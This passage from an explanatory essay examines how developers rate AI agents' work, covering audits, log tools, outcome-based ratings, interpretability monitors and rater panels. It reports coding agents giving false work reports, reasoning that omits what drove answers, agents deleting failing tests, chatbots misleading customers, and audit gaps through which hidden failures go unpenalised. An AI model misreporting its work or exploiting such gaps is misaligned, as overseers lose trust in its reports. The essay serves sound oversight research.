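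These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to demand a thorough review after simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports that coding agents gave to real developers. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place. The tests were real and the work was mostly finished, so a rater had little reason to doubt the report.

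### What a summary leaves out

Even an accurate summary omits most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs, using the same collection of developers' sessions as Yang and colleagues. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in 11.

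A summary has to be short, so it matters what it leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classed each step in the agent's plan, log and report as one of six types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, and compared the order of steps in the report with the order in the plan and in the log. When an agent had followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of .55 across the 2,327 sessions with all three records).

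The measure is coarse because most reports make few claims, and it doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone. But a rater who relies on the summary may learn least about the runs where something unexpected happened. Reports were also only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so how much a report omits gives the rater little warning of those sessions.

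### Written reasoning

Many systems write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can omit what determined an answer, so a rater can't rely on it to supply everything the summary leaves out. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

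Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Raters may not get the full reasoning either. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning, and it was so brief that they took it to be a summary.

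### Tools that read the log

Reviewers who can't read a whole log can search it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends simple methods such as counting messages and searching for phrases like "permission denied". These methods take almost no effort and can cover every run. But a search won't find error messages that the system has suppressed, so the reviewer needs to know which signs of concealment to look for.

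Other tools use an AI model as the reader. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which searches the log for evidence on each claim in a report. They gave it descriptions of common faults, such as a test result that belongs to an older version of the program. They compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the model it runs on, given the report and log but only a plain request to find false claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and the plain request caught 60%. For every 100 such claims present, FaithDetector would also wrongly flag about nine other claims, compared with about 16 for the plain request.

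In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", although users had to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector detected the error, but the plain request did not. People had produced the correct answers by checking the claims against the same logs, so the test can't measure how well the tool would work when a log is incomplete. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists whether logs contain enough evidence as an open problem.

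AI readers can also be lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether actions in the log supported an agent's claims, and checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model accepted 67% of these claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's decisions, but a developer who hadn't checked those decisions could have trained a system on them.

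*Transect*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, arranges a long run on a timeline and links each label to its place in the log. Its developers tried it on an agent that had produced 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by type of work five times, and all five labels matched for 82% of the outputs. Only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses, either because the agent did little of this or because the labelling missed it.

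The same model did the work and produced all five readings, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels were right. Checking outside records worked better in this case. The developers looked up the papers the agent had cited and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 in a paper people had written on the same problem.

### A few full inspections

Random audits can give developers a fair sample of an AI system's work, as they do for employers. Developers can pick runs at random after the work is finished and inspect the logs.

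Whether audits also deter hidden faults depends on how developers use the results. An employee may work more carefully just from hearing about audits, but training changes a system only through the scores it receives. In the first CUDA example, a rater who sees the log gives a hidden failure −2 and a visible failure −4. Suppose auditors inspect a share *q* of runs in full and give a hidden failure its true value of −5. If training averages the scores, a hidden failure gets −2 − 3*q*, which is still better than the score for a visible failure until auditors inspect two-thirds of the runs.

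A penalty reduces the number of audits needed. If auditors subtract another 37 points for each hidden failure they find, the average becomes −2 − 40*q*, and auditing slightly more than 5% of runs is enough. This assumes the auditors find every hidden failure in the runs they inspect. If they overlook one method of concealment, training will favour that method. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining a few expensive ratings of the full work with many cheap ratings of partial views, and looking for the best balance between them.

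Suppose a team has 200 reviewer-hours for several thousand runs. A brief look at the final answer and summary takes ten minutes, and a full inspection takes ten hours. Some runs contain a fault that only a full inspection reveals, such as tests that the system reported but never ran. The table shows the chance that the team catches at least one of these faults.

| How the team spends 200 hours | Fault in 1% of runs | Fault in 5% of runs | Fault in 10% of runs |
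|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 brief looks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 600 brief looks and 10 full inspections | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 full inspections | 18% | 64% | 88% |
| 100 inspections with a tool | 58% | 99% | Over 99% |

More hours would not help the team in the first row find the hidden fault, and 1,200 favourable ratings would probably make it more confident. Brief looks are still the best way to measure faults that anyone can see. If 10% of runs contain such a fault, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.9 percentage points with 1,200 looks and 1.2 with 600. The team therefore loses little precision by spending half its hours on full inspections, and gets its only chance to find the hidden fault.

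The last row assumes that a tool cuts each inspection to two hours and catches 87% of the faults. That was FaithDetector's rate for false claims in reports, and it may be lower for other faults. The row also assumes that the tool misses faults at random. If it always misses one kind of fault, inspecting more runs won't reveal it.

Once the team has found one case of a fault, it can search the other logs for more, whereas an employer usually can't go back and look at last month's work. The team would also have to correct the ratings of any affected runs, because training on the old ratings would keep reinforcing the fault.

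### Rating after the result is known

Employers sometimes learn about unseen work by waiting for its results, such as a repair that fails a month later. Luck often distorts an employee's few important results, but AI developers can reduce its effect by having a system run the same task many times. Waiting also keeps raters from settling on a rating because of a confident account that no one can check yet.

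Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied the timing of ratings with a chatbot that advises shoppers. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer lacks it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely describes the television as 8K and the customer is 90% sure of this, the purchase seems worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, worth 0. The customer would therefore rate the false answer higher straight after the conversation, but the honest one higher after the television arrives, because the purchase turns out to be worth −1.

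Liang and colleagues had an AI model play the customer, so that no real customers had to buy things and wait. The model decided what to buy, learned whether the item met the requirement, and only then compared the chatbot's answers. The simulated outcome has to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer. As long as it is, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer, even about facts the simulation has wrong.

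In a later test with 200 people, half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
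| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned the outcome, so immediate ratings could not have shown which one was better. This is strong evidence for waiting, but the case was an easy one. The chatbots used small models, and the outcome was a single fact that the researchers already had in a table. Simulating how a large program will behave after a year of use would be much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with many stages will need more adaptable simulations.

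For some work, the real result arrives soon enough for raters to use. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported fixing a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Ratings would be more accurate in such cases if developers collected them after the restart instead of after the report. Yang and colleagues traced what followed a user's challenge in 286 cases, and the agent spent a median of less than six minutes responding and correcting the problem. But users had noticed these faults. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and by then developers will have replaced the system that wrote it.

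### Reading internal activity

Employers can't see what an employee is thinking, but developers can record all of a model's internal activity as it works. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to activity in the brain. Raters can't understand the numbers until someone translates them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a model to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The first copy turns the numbers into a written description. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone, which is harder if the description leaves out too much. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers closely match the originals, but it doesn't directly require the description to be true, so the researchers checked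 their main examples with other methods.

One technique, used before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. Finding such cases could help raters decide which ratings to trust.

By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools of this kind to build monitors for models in public use. Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against harmful behaviour. Developers could still use them to choose some of the runs that people inspect in full. Using the descriptions directly as ratings would be riskier, because training might then change the internal activity to make the descriptions look better without changing the behaviour.

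## Would trained, numerous or accountable raters judge AI systems better?

A complete log is of little use to a rater who can't judge its contents, so developers also try to improve the ratings by training raters, hiring several for each task, giving them AI assistants or checking their work. Researchers have tested some of these measures on people rating AI systems, but the evidence for others comes only from workplaces.

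### Training towards a common standard

Projects that pay people to label data often train newcomers much as a frame-of-reference course trains supervisors. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual routine. Newcomers label a few documents that experts have already labeled, and the project compares the two sets of labels. If the labels match too rarely, the project retrains the newcomers or, preferably, makes the guidelines clearer.

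Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) measured raters' agreement with experts before and after training in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. Seven clinical trainees judged chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support, for instance on how directive each reply was. Each trainee scored about 400 items, attended a workshop on the group's disagreements, and then scored another 400. For six of them, agreement with the experts rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, to 78.8%. The seventh trainee's agreement fell slightly, to 69.0%, and the researchers dropped that person from the panel. The average gain across all seven was 3.8 points.

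This is close to a frame-of-reference experiment, but it had no control group, so practice alone or an easier second set could explain a gain of that size. As in workplace training, the measure is also partly circular, because the experts who set the correct scores had written the scales.

Many projects measure only whether raters agree. *CALICO* (2026) reports that calibrating four AI models to one human coder raised their agreement with that coder by 21 to 35 percentage points. They were labelling intimacy, and if the coder had an odd idea of what counts as intimacy, the models learned it too. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking guidelines for gaps before the experts' first practice round. This saves the experts time, but the goal is still agreement.

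Even very high agreement between raters can mean little. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether AI agents had completed real freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animated videos. The researchers used videos and documents to train these evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would, forgive flaws as small as those in a professional's version, and look for common AI faults such as unreadable text in images. They revised the instructions until evaluators agreed at least 85% of the time, and agreement reached 94.4% with the final version.

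But the best agent in that 2025 test succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), so the 94.4% agreement can't show that the training worked. When evaluators compared two agents' versions of a project, which is closer to what raters do in RLHF, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

Glaring errors made it easy to judge whether many of the projects had succeeded, so Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less on this as AI work improves. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge projects that had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. They examined the finished files rather than a record of how the agent made them, so no amount of training on this procedure would have helped them detect a skipped check that left no trace in the files.

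### Calibration without the missing view

In *I Code or AI Code* (2026), Fong, Xiang and colleagues trained eight people and an AI model to score kindergarten lessons on the same scales. The people took a two-day course, then did two practice rounds of five videos each, with individual feedback and a group discussion. The model received the manual and went through four practice cycles. In each cycle it received two lessons with the human scores, scored two more, and then received the human scores for those. The model had only transcripts of the lessons, while the people watched videos.

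Across the 71 lessons that the model and the people both scored afterwards, their agreement looked fairly good, with a weighted kappa of .681. This measure corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. But within each of the ten rating dimensions, the correlation between their scores was lower, ranging from .03 for productivity to .44 for positive climate.

Both results are possible because some dimensions nearly always score higher than others. On the seven-point scale, human raters gave average scores of 6.96 for the absence of negativity and 2.43 for concept development, while the model gave 5.87 and 2.83. A rater who knew only these typical scores would agree fairly well with other raters but could not tell a good lesson from a bad one. The model seems to have learned the usual scores from calibration better than it learned to distinguish between teachers.

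Some of the shortfall probably comes from what a transcript omits, such as tone of voice and movement around the room. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this more directly by giving an AI judge of teaching videos only the transcript, without the picture or sound. The judge's average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.55 to 1.07, and its correlation with the reference scores fell from .84 to .23. The researcher who set the reference scores had read the comments the judge made with full video, which probably makes that version look more accurate than it was, but the drop is large. These studies rated teaching rather than AI agents, but the same problem should arise when a well-trained rater reads an agent's summary instead of its log.

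### More people with the same view

Averaging does help with AI work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 online workers to check 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. A majority vote of about five or six people was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual ratings.

If the workers' errors had been independent, five of them voting would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual gain from voting was little more than a third of what independent errors would have allowed, presumably because the same sentences misled many of the workers.

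In Dong and colleagues' main experiment, 12 people with teaching experience rated a biology video whose narrator said that cells copy their DNA during the first phase of division. Cells actually copy it before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, although one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. The AI judge flagged the error. Another dozen similar raters would probably have missed it too, but a biologist would probably have caught it.

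Running one AI rater repeatedly can be even less informative. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, measured how closely two people trained on 30 examples agreed with each other, and how closely two runs of the same model did. Across six qualities of the feedback, weighted kappas ranged from .44 to .79 for the people and from .92 to 1.00 for the model. The researchers had chosen a setting that makes a model give nearly the same output each time, so the near-perfect agreement is not evidence that its ratings were right.

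### A panel with different views

A panel would cover more of the work if its members saw different parts of it. Suppose an AI agent adds foreign currencies to an online shop's checkout and makes five mistakes.

| Evaluator | What they examine | Mistake they could notice |
|---|---|---|
| User (the shop's owner) | The finished page | The currency menu is hard to find |
| Domain expert (an accountant) | Sample invoices | The tax is wrong for foreign sales |
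| Code reviewer | The program | It stores a password in readable text |
| Log auditor | The agent's commands | The agent deleted a test that kept failing |
| Automated checker | Thousands of trial orders | Very large orders crash the page |

If each evaluator notices the one mistake they can spot 60% of the time, the panel finds three of the five on average. At the same rate, there is a 99% chance that at least one of five shop owners would notice the hidden menu, but none would notice the other four mistakes.

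Averaging the panel's scores would lose much of this. One bad score among four good ones may mean that the agent deleted a test, even if it looks like a harsh critic's view of a good job. Someone should check the objection instead of treating it as one vote in five. But if each of the five evaluators independently objects to 10% of sound work, 41% of faultless jobs will draw at least one objection, so the developer also needs time to check them.

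None of these studies tested a panel like this on AI work. The case for it comes from workplaces, where raters in different roles hold different views of a manager. Those raters also tend to let one overall impression shape all their ratings, so developers should ask each evaluator only about the part they examined.

Developers can also use disagreement to decide what needs a closer look. In Mazeika and colleagues' comparisons of two agents, the researchers recorded indifference if one evaluator preferred the first agent, another preferred the second and a third saw a tie. That is a reasonable way to score a comparison, but it hides that two people saw something different.

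Jain and colleagues made better use of disagreement, in their case between runs of one AI model. They had the model check each sentence 50 times, with settings that let the answers vary, and sent the sentence to people if no more than 62% of the usable answers agreed. On the 280 sentences sent to people, the model was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. The model was right on about 92% of the other sentences. Using human verdicts for the 280 and the model's for the others raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The method can't catch an error that the model repeats in nearly every run.

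### AI critics

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an early AI critic, CriticGPT, to help raters. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and used these bugs to train the critic. CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT.

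The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its comments agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without the critic, they gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem. The result still suggests that a different kind of reviewer can find more problems than a second rater of the same kind.

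These were mostly short programs, without the long logs that agents produce. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the assisted ratings would produce a better system. They warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases, which training could reinforce.

Several passes by a critic generally find more than a single pass does, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes, but false alarms can also accumulate. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), two AI models and several people looked for usability problems in screenshots. The false-alarm rates were 17% and 18% for the models and between 0 and 14% for the people. Some of the models' false alarms were guesses about things a screenshot can't show, such as whether the program would respond to a click. An AI critic with a partial view may therefore fill gaps with guesses, much as a supervisor does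 when scoring teamwork they never saw.

### Evidence or a verdict?

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI assistant's work to show raters, using the sentences the AI was least sure about. Individual raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, so the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out.

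Showing people only web searches and quotations from the resulting pages worked better. Accuracy rose to 79.3% when the AI was right, and was 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people with this evidence voted on the hard sentences and the AI's verdicts were used for the rest.

Another idea is to have AI systems argue against each other. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes an adversarial process to help people rate fact-checking notes, partly so that they don't judge a note by how persuasive it sounds. Jain and colleagues tested a simple debate, in which raters saw one AI argument for each verdict, and found that it neither misled nor helped them.

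In a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the hard sentences, and the full output, which included a verdict and confidence, lowered it. Practice may explain the improvement, but weaker raters may also have dropped out. A developer that tests an assistant once can't assume it will still help the same workforce months later.

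Dong and colleagues' 12 raters scored every video alone, then saw the AI judge's scores and comments and could revise their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on the five-point scale, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 when measured against reference scores made without AI. No group rated twice without help, so a second look could explain some of the gain. The raters also agreed more with one another, as one would expect if they had all read the same comments.

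The researchers had also planted 26 wrong scores among the AI's. Raters knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its output. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. If 5% of an assistant's scores were wrong in ordinary use, raters with these rates would object to 22 wrong scores and 95 right ones out of every 1,000, so fewer than one in five objections would be justified.

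Having raters commit to a score before they see the AI's is an easy precaution against relying too much on the AI. When Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) checked an automatic grader in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, three trained people wrote their own marking criteria and graded the answers before they saw any automatic criteria or scores. This kept their judgements independent, but the researchers did not measure how much difference it made.

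### Separating the user from the rater

A developer could ask someone who has not worked with an AI system to rate it, because a person who has worked with it for an hour has heard its reassurances and may have come to like it. Peck and Levashina's comparison of interviewers with observers is consistent with this proposal, though the difference they found could be due to chance. The studies of AI raters covered here did not make this comparison, so the proposal rests on weak workplace evidence.

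A separate rater who reads the whole conversation will also read the AI system's reassurances. Developers, unlike a hospital, can remove the system's account of its own work and show the rater only the task, the log and the results. But the user knows things the rater doesn't, such as what they wanted and whether the program still worked the next morning. The user could report those facts, leaving the score to the rater.

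### Letting raters answer "could not tell"

Raters of AI work can sometimes decline a task, but they rarely do. McAleese and colleagues' contractors declined only 4% of programs, usually because the task was broken or not in English. The researchers saw that some contractors lacked the knowledge they needed, for instance of a particular programming library, yet most of them continued anyway. Similarly, the rater who admitted to not knowing enough biology still accepted the narrator's explanation.

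Jain and colleagues' workers could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged it and the analysis counted it as wrong. Under that rule, a rater does better by guessing. Suppose instead that a correct rating earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "could not tell" earns nothing. A rater with a probability *p* of being right would expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, so raters would have a reason to answer only when *p* is above 75%. These studies did not test whether this proposed scoring would improve ratings of AI systems.

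Developers would also have to decide how training should treat a "could not tell" answer. If they discard unclear cases, such as the quiet log in the CUDA example, a hidden failure may go unpenalised while a visible one still lowers the score, so training favours hiding failures. If they treat the answer as a bad rating, the system has a reason to document everything, even when that makes the work worse. Sending the case to someone who can read the commands avoids both problems, provided the log contains them.

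### Auditing the raters

Developers can check raters by giving them work with known faults. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy, and making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

A similar audit would suit people who rate AI agents. A developer could remove an error message from a log, or the record of a test the agent claims to have run, and see whether raters notice the gap. The audit should also include sound work, because otherwise a rater who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

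Mazeika and colleagues audited their evaluators' real verdicts by rechecking every project the evaluators had passed, which was practical because so few had passed. Two researchers also re-evaluated one agent's work on each of 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected work. That result is still compatible with a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's success rate.

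AI can help choose which ratings to recheck. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared ways of finding wrong labels in sets of images. In one set of about 50,000 images, random checks flagged 4,866 correct labels as suspect, and the best AI critic flagged 2,692. Developers can correct errors with fewer checks by targeting them, but they still need some random checks to estimate how many errors remain.

Raters might also take more care if they know in advance that they must explain their scores, as students did in Mero and Motowidlo's experiment. Badawi and colleagues had reviewers highlight the words behind each score, and Mazeika and colleagues required a written justification. Neither team compared these raters with others who didn't have to explain their scores, so the benefit for AI work is only inferred from research on appraisal.

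The value of auditing raters depends largely on what the auditor compares their ratings with. If a developer marks raters down for differing from the majority, a rater who had spotted the mistake in the biology video would have looked like the worst on the panel. Raters who learn this will try to predict what their colleagues think. The auditor needs evidence that the raters lacked, such as the full log or the eventual result, and should recheck a lone objection before counting it as an error.
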